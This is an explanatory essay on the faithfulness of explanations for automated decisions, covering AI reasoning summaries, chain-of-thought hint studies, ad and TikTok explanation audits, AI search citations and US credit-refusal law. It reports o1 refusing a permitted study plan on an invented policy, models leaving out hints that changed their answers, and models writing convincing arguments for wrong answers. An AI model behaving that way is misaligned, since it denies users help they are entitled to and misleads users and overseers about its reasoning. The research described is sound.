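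The o1 system card contains a case where an accurate summary of the model's reasoning would have helped. A user asked for help with a study plan, apparently for an application to a Chinese university. The model decided in its chain of thought that writing the plan would be academic cheating, and replied only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". A user who knew the reason could have pointed out that the plan was allowed, but OpenAI doesn't report what the summary said. A GPT-4o monitor flagged 91 of 102,443 responses (0.09%) as cases where the model had invented a policy and used it to withhold information.

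Researchers could measure accuracy by extending the hint method. They would keep the cases where a hint changed the answer and the chain of thought mentioned it, and then count how many summaries mention it too. The result has to be combined with the model's own omissions:

chance that the user reads about the hint = chance that the chain of thought mentions it × chance that the summary keeps it

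Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned about 25% of the hints it used. A summary that kept every mention would still omit about three-quarters of the hints. If it kept 90% of the mentions, it would include about 22.5% of the hints, and if it kept half, about 12.5%.

Anyone can run this test on open-weight models, because their chain of thought is available. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss can return the raw chain of thought and a summary in the same reply. However, the results would apply to the summarizer tested, not to the one in ChatGPT.

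*Lie to Me* (2026) compared the chains of thought and final answers of 12 open-weight models. About 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged a hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. If every answer that acknowledged the hint followed a chain of thought that also did, about a third of the acknowledgements carried over. The same model wrote both texts, so these figures don't measure how well a second model summarizes reasoning, which is a different task that it may do better. But they do show how much a model can leave out when it writes for a reader, even with its reasoning available.

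### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A second model that is given only the question and the answer has to find reasons that fit the answer. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, tested cases where the answer is wrong. They call an explanation adversarially helpful if it makes a wrong answer look right.

Researchers took 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense and picked the second-best answer to each. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of. The correct answer was "control", but ChatGPT had to argue for "trouble". It wrote that governments face various conflicts and challenges, which can hinder decisions, and concluded that "trouble" was "definitely correct".

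People recruited online rated how convincing each wrong answer was as 1, 3 or 5, first without the explanation and then with it. They also rated how factually correct the explanation was.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Answer's rating before | Answer's rating after | Change | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | +0.57 | 4.68 |
| Claude (2023 version) | 3.66 | 3.72 | +0.06 | 3.86 |
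| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 3.74 | 3.84 | +0.10 | 4.04 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but two were tiny, and the large one, for GPT-4, is less impressive than it looks. Raters gave the "before" ratings without having seen an explanation, and the wrong answers were the same in all three rows, so these ratings should have been about equal. They differ by up to 0.78, which is more than GPT-4's gain. The group that rated GPT-4's explanations seems to have started more sceptical, and even after reading them it rated the answers lower than the other two groups did. Ajwani and colleagues also report poor agreement between raters, and they had no comparison group that rated the answers twice without an explanation.

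The correctness scores are more revealing, because readers thought that GPT-4's arguments for wrong answers contained almost no factual errors. A second model can build a misleading explanation from statements that a reader would accept individually, as with Ms Hale's missing receipts.

Ajwani and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to look for ten persuasion techniques in the explanations. For the commonsense questions, 90% of GPT-4's explanations stressed the chosen answer's advantages over the others, and 79% used evidence selectively. In a second task, about whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90% of the explanations from each model reframed the question. These rates are hard to interpret because the researchers instructed the models to write one-sided arguments. For the commonsense questions, they told the model not to acknowledge that any other option was possible. They also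 didn't count the techniques in explanations of right answers, though they expect to find them there too. If they are correct, noticing the techniques would not help a reader spot a wrong answer.

Having another model check the explanations didn't look promising either. Ajwani and colleagues used three models as judges. Two of them gave higher ratings when there was an explanation, and none of the three gave ratings that correlated significantly with those of the human raters.

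All of these models are obsolete, and few developers would tell a model to argue for a wrong answer. But a developer who writes "Explain to the customer why this claim needs review" has also told the model that the claim needs review, without asking whether it does. A simple check is to give the second model the opposite result. If Ms Hale's insurer told it that the tool had approved her claim, it might write that the amount was plausible and the description of the burst pipe consistent. If the model can justify either result equally well from the same form, its explanation doesn't show her why the tool chose one of them.

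Ajwani and colleagues advise developers to give the explaining model as many of the deciding model's intermediate signals as possible.

### Turning scores and recommendations into sentences

Feature scores are one such signal. SHAP, for instance, divides the difference between an average output and a particular output among the inputs. For Ms Hale's claim, the figures might look like this (they are invented, and the tool sends any claim that scores above 50 for review):

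| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Average claim | 30 |
| Postcode | +32 |
| Claim amount | +6 |
| Three years without a claim | −4 |
| Ms Hale's score | 64 |

A second model could accurately write that her postcode was the main reason for the review and that the amount had a small effect. It could also make each of the mistakes that Herrewijnen and colleagues warn about by omitting the postcode, giving the amount equal weight, or adding that her area has seen many false claims. The table does not show why the postcode raised the score, so it does not support the last statement, even though that statement sounds like an interpretation of the table.

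Software can catch some of these errors by comparing the text with the table of SHAP scores. It can check that the text names the largest contribution, gets the plus and minus signs right and lists the factors in the correct order. It can't check a reason that isn't in the table, so a developer would do better to forbid the second model from adding one. Even an accurate description of the scores will name the wrong cause if SHAP has misattributed the result.

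Recommendations are harder to explain because the second model often gets no scores. Suppose an online bookshop ranks a Swedish crime novel first because many other customers clicked on it. A second model receives the customer's last ten purchases and the publisher's description, and writes, "You enjoy detective stories set in cold places." That is true of the customer and fits the novel, but it isn't why the novel was ranked first. Unlike TikTok's fixed list of reasons, such sentences are too varied for anyone at the company to approve in advance.

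Evaluating this text requires two error rates. The first is the share of explanations that contain a false statement about the book or the customer, which a checker can find by comparing the text with the description and the purchase history. The second is the share that give a reason with no effect on the ranking. Measuring it requires removing the detective novels from the history and running the ranking again. The sentence about cold places would pass the first check and fail the second. It might still help the customer choose a book, but it would mislead a customer who deleted old purchases hoping to see different recommendations.

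### Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

If a language model produced the answer, the developer can ask that model for the explanation instead. By Sarkar's argument, this should make little difference, because a self-explanation is also just predicted text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* ran its prediction test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, with questions about health, business and ethics.

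The paper scores an explanation by how much of the possible improvement in an observer's predictions it delivers. If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has delivered 9 of the 30 percentage points available, so it scores 30%. Self-explanations scored between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. Explanations written by other models helped the observer less, even when those models were more capable.

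This is evidence of self-knowledge by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, since the models' reports were more informative than an outsider's guesses. It doesn't prove that the models observe their own computation. A model may state a general rule it tends to follow, such as putting a patient's safety before cost, while another model states its own rule. Such reports are still useful for predicting behaviour.

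The result is also consistent with the hint experiments, because an explanation can correctly describe how a model weighs safety against cost and still leave out a professor's opinion that changed the answer. The gains were far from complete, and the paper classes 5% to 15% of self-explanations, depending on the model, as egregiously misleading.

Having a stronger or more fluent model write the explanation can therefore make it read better while telling the user less about the model that gave the answer. A developer who wants a friendlier tone could have the answering model state its reasons first and let the second model change only the wording, but someone would have to check that the rewrite keeps those reasons. Ms Hale's insurer can't do this because its scoring model can't write. The insurer can only give the second model the scores, including the 32 points for her postcode, and allow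 it to mention them.

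## Audits of explanations in deployed products

Ms Hale's insurer can look up the 32 points that her postcode added to her score. Outsiders can't, but they can test some of the reasons a product displays by controlling a fact the reasons refer to and then reading the explanation. Someone who opens a new account and never comments on anything knows that a reason mentioning past comments is false. Someone who buys an advertisement knows which audience they requested and can compare it with the reasons viewers are given.

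Both methods are better at exposing false reasons than at confirming true ones. A single false statement is enough to prove that the product can display false statements, but a true statement may describe something that had no effect on the output.

### Buying ads to learn the intended audience

Since 2014, Facebook has let users ask why they are seeing an ad. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues used a browser extension to collect 26,173 ads and their explanations from 35 co-workers and family members.

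Those ads came from other advertisers, whose targeting choices the researchers couldn't see. So the researchers also ran 135 campaigns of their own, with ads recommending a holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice. They targeted attributes that Facebook had already assigned to the volunteers, and bid about three times the suggested price so that the ads would be shown. Ninety-six of the campaigns reached at least one volunteer, and the researchers collected 254 explanations from 14 people.

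Most explanations had two parts. The first gave "one reason" for the ad, such as an interest in electronic music. The second said that there might be other reasons, and listed an age range, a gender and a location. The researchers compared both parts with what they had chosen:

| What the researchers chose | What the explanation showed |
|---|---|
| Two or three attributes that viewers had to have | One of them |
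| Two attributes of the same type | The more common one, in all 52 explanations |
| People without a certain attribute | Nothing about the exclusion |
| An attribute supplied by Acxiom, a company that sells personal data | Acxiom's name, but not the attribute |
| No location | The viewer's current location, as a possible reason |

The sample of fourteen people is small but large enough for most of these findings. Andreou and colleagues asked whether the explanations could be incomplete or misleading, and one clear case is enough to show that they can be. The sample is weaker evidence for the rule behind the explanations, and the researchers say only that their results suggest it.

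### How the rule could hide a sensitive attribute

When an advertiser chose two attributes of the same type, Facebook's explanation seemed to show the one that more people had. The explanation for an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) mentioned only video games.

A lender might want to reach people interested in debt relief without letting them know it. It could also require that they have an interest many people share, such as music. Viewers would then read that the lender wants to reach people interested in music. That is true, but the debt relief requirement would account for nearly all of the narrowing of the audience. The more common the added interest, the better it hides the real target, because it removes fewer people from the audience.

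When the attributes were of different types, the order of preference was demographic facts, interests, lists of contact details that the advertiser had uploaded, and then behaviour. An advertiser could therefore hide an interest by adding a demographic fact, or hide a behaviour by adding almost any other attribute. Andreou and colleagues cite earlier research in which users often considered behavioural attributes more sensitive than demographic ones.

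Advertisers could tell Facebook not to show an ad to anyone with a certain attribute, but none of the 26,173 explanations mentioned an exclusion. Neither did the explanations in three campaigns that the researchers ran to check. If an employer had used exclusions to keep a job ad away from one group, the explanation would not have shown it.

Nearly the opposite rule would serve the user better. Andreou and colleagues note that an attribute shared by 1% of users is more informative to a viewer than one shared by 90%. They also suggest ranking attributes by sensitivity, though people differ in what they find sensitive.

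### A location that nobody had chosen

In 65 campaigns, the researchers didn't specify a location. In every explanation, Facebook still told the viewer that the advertiser might want to reach people in a particular place, which was always the viewer's location at the time. Facebook seems to have filled the gap in the template with what it knew about the viewer.

Andreou and colleagues call these explanations misleading but not incorrect, because the location appeared only in the part about other possible reasons. They don't think Facebook intended to mislead anyone. Even so, a viewer in Nice who reads that an advertiser may want to reach people in Nice will probably conclude that the advertiser does.

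Researchers who buy ads can learn only part of why a user sees one. The advertiser's choices determine who is eligible to see an ad. Facebook then holds an auction among the ads each user is eligible to see, and its own system influences which one wins. Andreou and colleagues left this second stage for later research. Facebook's explanations at the time also left it out, so even a complete list of the advertiser's choices would not have told users why they saw one ad instead of another.

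### When AI chooses the audience

That second stage has become more important since 2018. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024 and introduced tools that find an audience for the advertiser. One tool, Advantage+ audience, uses past purchases, browsing and the behaviour of similar users, so the advertiser doesn't have to name any interests.

Meta has also changed its explanations since 2018, so the findings from that year apply to an older version. In *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023), Meta announced that the explanations would include topics summarizing how a user's activity on and off Facebook "may inform" the models that choose ads. It extended the new version to Instagram's feed later that year, to Stories in 2024 and to Reels in April 2025.

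Cai, Shenoy and Gupta (2023), the engineers who built the update, write in *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* that it was hard because the models make "nonintuitive connections" between a user's activity and an ad, several models work in a chain, and the explanation has to be ready in one or two seconds. A short list of intuitive topics is readable, but it may not capture a connection that isn't intuitive.

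*Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) examined the explanations after these changes. In early 2024, 201 participants sent the researchers 3,868 Facebook ads with their explanations. The researchers couldn't see which advertisers had used Advantage+, so they looked for indirect evidence in local ads, such as those for a nearby event or a house for sale. They expected the explanations for these ads to mention a local area or something the user had done.

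For 67% of the local ads, the explanation gave only general facts about the user, such as being at least 18 and living in the United States. For another 17% it mentioned an interest, and for 16% it mentioned an activity, such as a visit to the advertiser's website.

If the explanation for a dentist's ad is that the dentist wanted to reach every adult in the country, a viewer in Ohio who lives three streets away from the dentist won't believe it. The explanation may still accurately record the dentist's choices, if the dentist set no limits and left the rest to Meta's model, but it would omit the model that picked the viewer. Castleman and Korolova consider this a likely reason for the pattern, but say they can't confirm it.

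General reasons were also common before 2024. In *Exploring Facebook's "Why Am I Seeing This Ad" Feature*, Angus, Burgess and colleagues (2023) collected more than 760,000 sightings of Facebook ads from 1,817 Australians. Facebook gave age, gender and location as the reasons for most ads. The researchers did not buy ads themselves, so they couldn't check these reasons against what the advertisers had chosen.

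An explanation should also help users change what they see. Castleman and Korolova asked a random half of their participants to tell Facebook that they wanted to see less about parenting or weight control. A week later, most of the ads participants saw on these topics came with only general reasons, so participants couldn't tell from them what else to change.

The researchers conclude that the "See less" setting itself is ineffective, but their figures are less clear. By their scoring, the share of parenting ads fell from 16.3% to 13.9% among people who used the setting and rose from 13.0% to 19.1% among the others. The share of weight-control ads rose in both groups, but less among people who used the setting. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only 46 people used the setting for parenting and 28 for weight control, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

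### Comparing two disclosures by the same platform

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users "meaningful information" about the main parameters used to determine who sees an ad. The largest platforms must also publish a searchable archive of their ads, including the main targeting criteria. Auditors can therefore also compare the explanation a user sees with the archive entry for the same ad. If the two don't match, the auditor can tell that at least one is wrong or incomplete without knowing why the user was actually shown the ad.

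In *A Year Under the DSA* (2026), Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues studied 48,511 explanations shown to users in Germany on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. Google's archive entries omitted 46.5% of the targeting attributes users saw, and X's omitted 28.9%. Meta's archive lists only demographic facts and locations, although Meta's explanations to users also mention interests.

The archives of all three companies also list every targeting choice as the advertiser's. Benzaamia and colleagues ran their own ads and found that the platforms had added some of the criteria. This resembles the 2018 case of the location that the advertiser had not chosen, but it now also misleads regulators and journalists.

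The explanations shown to users differed widely. Facebook and Instagram gave fairly detailed and consistent ones, which partly separate the advertiser's choices from Meta's inferences, mostly for ads based on interests. YouTube's were largely generic and left out some of the criteria in tests with purchased ads. X sometimes told users only that the reason was not available, which is unhelpful but doesn't give them a false reason.

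This is the most recent of these audits to check Meta's explanations, and its data end in March 2025. Meta (2025) has since announced that, from 16 December 2025, it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalize content and ads. If a conversation about back pain leads to an ad for a mattress, an explanation that mentions only an interest in furniture leaves out the main cause. An auditor could test for this by having new accounts discuss different subjects with Meta's assistant, then comparing the ads they get and the reasons given for them.

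### Comments that nobody wrote

TikTok began to explain its recommendations in December 2022. A user opens the share menu on a video and taps a question mark to see a list of reasons. TikTok picks these from a fixed set, much as lenders do when they refuse credit. In *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022), TikTok promised "reasons why a particular video was recommended to you".

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested TikTok's explanations for its recommendations with automated accounts whose behaviour they controlled completely. One account never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. The explanations always included some reasons that apply to everyone, such as a video's popularity in the user's country.

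Outside audits rarely produce evidence this strong. The researchers could tell the explanation was wrong without knowing how TikTok ranks videos, because comments that don't exist can't have influenced the ranking. The result doesn't show what caused the mistake. TikTok's list of reasons groups comments with watching, liking, sharing and searching, so a rule might have detected some other interaction and picked the wrong sentence from the group. The rule might also have had no connection to the account's history.

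The 34% comes from one account with unusual behaviour, so it does not estimate how often TikTok misleads its users. If the account had commented, the audit would have counted the explanation as compatible with its behaviour whether or not the comments had any effect, so the share of unfaithful explanations could be higher than the share of impossible ones. For ordinary users, the share of unfaithful explanations could also be lower than 34%, because a rule that wrongly credits comments to an inactive account may be right more often about an active one.

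### What "may include" covers

TikTok introduced its list of reasons with the words "may include," as Social Media Today noted at the launch. Facebook and Meta use similar wording: "There may be other reasons" and "may inform," respectively.

The word "may" can express real uncertainty about a signal's effect. A ranking model combines many signals, and its developers might be unable to tell which one made the difference for a particular video.

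TikTok's "may include" wording doesn't excuse a false statement about the user. "You commented on similar videos" claims that the user wrote comments and that those comments contributed to the recommendation. "May include" weakens only the second claim. TikTok can look up whether an account has ever commented, so it has no reason to be uncertain about the first.

For users who did comment, the hedge makes the explanation almost impossible to refute. If they showed that their comments had no influence, TikTok could reply that it had only said they might. But an explanation compatible with every possible cause gives users no reason to expect that commenting less would change their feed. The hedge protects the company more than it informs users, who are likely to read the list in a menu called "Why this video" as an answer.

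Later research on TikTok has focused on the feed. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), for example, developed a method for auditing the mobile app and used it to study TikTok's user controls. None of the later audits covered here retested the explanations, so the 34% figure applies to the feature as it was when Mousavi and colleagues collected their data, before May 2024.

### Checking the links in AI search

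A citation is easier to audit than an explanation such as "You commented on similar videos", because anyone can open the cited page and check whether it supports the statement.

In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Grok 3 gave a link that led to an error page in 154 of its 200 answers.

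The task was artificial, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. But an invented web address is the clearest kind of false citation, because the model can't have taken anything from a page that never existed.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rate about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to ordinary questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious problems with sources in 31%. The sourcing problems included missing sources as well as misleading ones, so the 31% isn't a rate of false citations. The broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies credit their work, but because so many newsrooms took part, one organization's strictness is less likely to explain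 the result.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) automated the checking in *DeepTRACE* to cover many more statements. They collected answers from the websites of ChatGPT, You.com, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, because the developer versions didn't return everything a user sees. Software split each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited. A language model then judged whether each source supported each statement.

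An invented answer about a bridge shows why they kept two separate records:

| Statement | Cited source | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A | A |
| It is 400 metres long. | B | C |
| It cost £2 million. | B | None |

Only one of the three citations is accurate, but two of the three statements are supported. Source C confirms the length, although the answer cites source B for it. A reader who opened only the cited pages would think the answer had less support than it does.

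Citation accuracy in the products ranged from 40% to 80%. Deep research modes search at length and write a report. The share of statements that no listed source supported was 74.6% in You.com's mode and 97.5% in Perplexity's. Some products also listed many sources that they never cited. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues argue that such lists create a false impression of validation, since a reader may assume that the answer draws on every source listed.

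The 97.5% figure for unsupported statements calls for caution because it is hard to reconcile with Perplexity's citation accuracy of at least 40%. A citation can be accurate only if the statement it is attached to is supported, and only 2.5% of statements were. Those few statements would therefore need to have at least 40% of all the citations. This is possible if most statements had no citation, but such a report would be unusual.

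In 100 test cases, the automated judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human annotators, which is moderate agreement by the paper's description. If half of the pairs were truly supported and the judge erred equally often in both directions, it would have been wrong about 19 times in 100. Around 15% of the links couldn't be read, often because of a paywall, so a statement supported only by one of those pages might have counted as unsupported.

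These products have changed since 2025. In the newer research reports that *Cited but Not Verified* evaluated, dead links were less of a problem than working links to pages that don't support the answer. A reader can find a dead link by clicking it, but has to read the linked page to notice that it doesn't support the answer.

### Legal and medical tools

Lawyers and doctors have more to lose than most users if they don't check a source. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested research tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. These tools search a database of real cases and statutes before they answer, and the companies had advertised them as avoiding or eliminating invented citations.

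The tools still gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support its claim. Some of the questions were deliberately difficult, including ones that rested on a false premise, so the tools' error rate in a lawyer's everyday work could be lower.

A search tool of this kind largely prevents citations to cases that don't exist. It can still cite a real case, with the correct name, date and link, for something the court never decided. A lawyer who checks only that the case exists will miss the error.

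Wu and colleagues (2025) built an automated checker for medical citations, described in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, and had doctors review its judgements. They tested seven general-purpose models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained something the cited sources didn't fully support.

GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. These figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, 51% of two-statement answers and 83% of five-statement answers would contain at least one. Because of this clustering, checking one citation gives a reader some information about the others in the same answer.

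These models and tools date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger. The rates apply to what professionals were using then and shouldn't be taken as estimates for late 2026.

### Support is not use

All of these audits measure citation correctness. They can disprove what a citation implies about an answer's origin, but they can't confirm it.

If a cited page doesn't exist, the model can't have based its answer on it. If the page exists but has nothing to do with the statement it is cited for, the model almost certainly didn't use it. A page that covers the subject but contradicts the answer is weaker evidence, because the model may have used the page and misread it.

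A citation may be post-rationalized even when the page supports the statement. A product could raise its citation accuracy from 60% to 95% by searching for better-matching pages after writing each answer, but readers would learn no more than before about where the answers came from.

An outsider can get better evidence by controlling a page that the product finds. They can publish an invented fact on a new website, wait until an assistant repeats it with a link, then change the page and see whether the answer changes too. The planting probe could work in a similar way. But the auditor can't choose which pages the product retrieves or stop it from using others, and the product may keep an old copy of the page for some time.

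### How often people open the sources

A supporting citation helps only readers who open it, and few do. The Pew Research Center (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

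In many of these searches, people had little reason to check the summary. Someone looking up when a shop closes, for example, may reasonably accept the summary's answer. The searches that triggered a summary may also have differed from those that didn't, so the summaries may not have caused the whole drop from 15% to 8%. The data cover only Google, so they don't show how often lawyers open the cases that a research tool cites.

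Even so, 1% is so low that most readers can't be using the links to check answers. An unopened link can still make an answer look researched, whether or not the page supports the statement. Similarly, a templated reason behind a menu may reassure people by being available, even if they never read it.

### What outside audits can't reach

Audits usually use data from only a few accounts. Andreou and colleagues tested their own ads on 14 people, and the best-known result about TikTok's explanations comes from a single account. A few accounts are enough to prove that false explanations occur, but not to estimate how often ordinary users get one. Larger collections, such as those from Australia and Germany, give better estimates of what platforms display, but for most of the ads in them, nobody knows what the advertiser chose.

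The findings also go out of date quickly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months repeating earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations, though not of its explanations. An earlier study had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in the new audit, watching a video had the strongest effect. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were only about 10% similar, compared with 35% in the earlier study, which makes it harder to attribute a difference between two accounts to anything the auditor did.

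TikTok banned 5 of the auditors' automated accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. When the auditors requested their accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing history was almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Data from genuine accounts that used only the website had the same gaps. An auditor who likes 50 videos on the website may therefore be testing an account with no likes in TikTok's records. This doesn't affect the finding about the account that never commented, because missing records can't create comments. It would matter to an auditor trying to show that TikTok's explanation left out a real like.

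No outside audit observes what happened inside the product. To detect a stated reason that is true but irrelevant to the ranking, an auditor would have to run the ranking again without it, on the same videos at the same moment, and only the platform can do that.

Even auditors with a legal mandate don't always get enough evidence to check how a platform's recommendations work. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an annual independent audit, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the resulting reports. KPMG, which audited TikTok, had to assess whether recommendations changed properly when users changed their settings. It reported that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" TikTok had made to its recommender systems during the period. EY, which audited Facebook and Instagram, wrote that it had inspected the service and found the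 options available and easy to reach. That kind of inspection doesn't establish whether the options have the effects the platform describes.

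## Reasons given for credit refusals

United States federal law entitles a person refused credit to the lender's reasons and sets how accurate those reasons must be. Lenders often use software that picks the reasons from a fixed list of short, standard sentences, as TikTok's software does. The credit rules therefore provide a worked-out legal answer to when such a sentence misstates the cause of a decision.

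### What US law treats as a false reason

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress amended in 1976, and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to explain credit refusals, closed accounts and unfavourable changes to a customer's terms. The lender must state the specific, principal reasons or tell the customer how to get them. Saying that an applicant didn't reach the qualifying score isn't enough. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history that gives examples of what applicants should learn instead, such as that they changed jobs too recently or already have too much debt.

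The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes an official interpretation of these rules. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires lenders to give faithful reasons, which must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses someone because of a score may cite only factors in the scoring system, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose that, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

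Many lenders combine a score with a human decision, and the reasons for a refusal must then come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses the loan, the lender must give the officer's reasons. If the score is neither high enough to pass nor low enough to fail, and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender also can't just pass on the factors that lowered the applicant's credit bureau score, because those explain the score and not the lender's decision.

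Another of these rules covers situations much like Ms Hale's missing receipts. A lender may not give "incomplete application" as the reason for a refusal if the application lacks some information but contains enough for a decision. Her insurer's tool had all the information required to score her claim, so the paragraph about receipts would have been unlawful in a credit case.

However, the standard does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so an applicant who is told the true cause may still not know what to do about it.

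A false reason for refusing credit defeats two purposes of requiring lenders to explain their decisions. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983) and *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), US federal appeals courts held that lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Congress also wanted applicants to be able to correct mistakes in their records.

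### Ticking the closest box

Regulation B includes a sample form that lenders can use for their notices. According to JD Supra's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials*, the form lists 23 reasons and has a space for any other. If the real reason isn't listed, the lender has to write it in. Under the regulation's appendix, a lender doesn't comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed".

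This problem is older than machine learning. In the Fischl case, the lender told the applicant that his credit references were insufficient. The court found this misleading or at best too vague, and criticized the lender for using the checklist perfunctorily.

The CFPB applied the same rules to complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements addressed to the agencies that enforce the law. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that lenders may not use a model for credit decisions if it is too complicated for them to identify the reasons for a refusal, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a note, it added that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders using them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. It warned that this might be impossible for some models.

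*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses the checklist of reasons for refusing credit. In one example, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, and the lender gives the reason as "insufficient projected income". The CFPB thought giving this reason would probably break the law, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts a low income.

In another example, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop. The CFPB thought that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and that the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. It cited a 2008 complaint in which another federal agency alleged that the lender CompuCredit had cut customers' limits for using their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

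In *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023), the law firm Covington objected that the second circular contradicted existing law and that the CFPB had written it without asking for public comment. The objection is weak against the circular's main point, since the rule about the closest box was already in the regulation, but stronger against the shopping example. If a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, the law doesn't obviously require the lender to name the type of shop.

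### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 in a Federal Register notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It said it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require. It left open the possibility of reissuing some of the documents. The National Consumer Law Center counts 67 withdrawn documents and points out that the CFPB didn't dispute the content of any of them in the notice.

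Lenders must still give accurate reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty rests on the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation. The circulars imposed no legal requirements of their own. The CFPB rolled back some fair-lending rules in 2026, as Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* mentions, but the passages about accurate reasons remain in the interpretation on its website. A lender with an inaccurate checklist now has less reason to expect a visit from the CFPB, but applicants can still sue, and states can still enforce federal consumer law.

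Some states are also adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will apply when an automated system materially influences an adverse decision about credit, insurance, housing, jobs or several other matters. Within 30 days, the company must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name and version, the types of personal data it used and the sources of that data. The person can have incorrect data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services.

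The Colorado statute requires the human reviewer to have access to the principal factors behind the system's output, but doesn't list them among the things the company must tell the consumer. Borrowers will still get the principal reasons under federal law. But someone whose insurance claim is denied could receive an accurate notice that names the software and lists "address" among the types of data it used, without learning that the address decided the outcome.

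### Calculating a reason

Lenders that score applicants usually determine the reasons for a refusal by comparing the refused applicant with a reference applicant. The software calculates how many points the refused applicant lost on each factor relative to the reference, ranks the losses, and translates the largest ones into standard phrases called reason codes.

Suppose that a lender uses this formula:

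score = 3 × years of credit history − 2 × debt ratio in tens of per cent

An applicant with 4 years of history and a debt ratio of 60% scores 12 − 12 = 0, and the lender refuses the loan. The reason depends on the reference (all figures are invented):

| Reference applicant | Years of history | Debt ratio | Points lost on history | Points lost on debt | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average approved applicant | 7 | 40% | 9 | 4 | Length of credit history |
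| Barely approved applicant | 5 | 20% | 3 | 8 | Debt ratio |
| Average of all applicants | 6 | 50% | 6 | 2 | Length of credit history |

The CFPB's interpretation lists two acceptable references: applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and all applicants. It doesn't list the average approved applicant, though the CFPB accepts any method that gives substantially similar results. In this example, the two listed references give different top reasons for the same refusal, and the lender may use either.

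Both factors lowered the score, so neither reason is false in the way that Ms Hale's were. The reasons differ because they come from different comparisons. One shows how the applicant differs from people who were barely approved, and the other shows where the applicant is weakest relative to everyone who applied.

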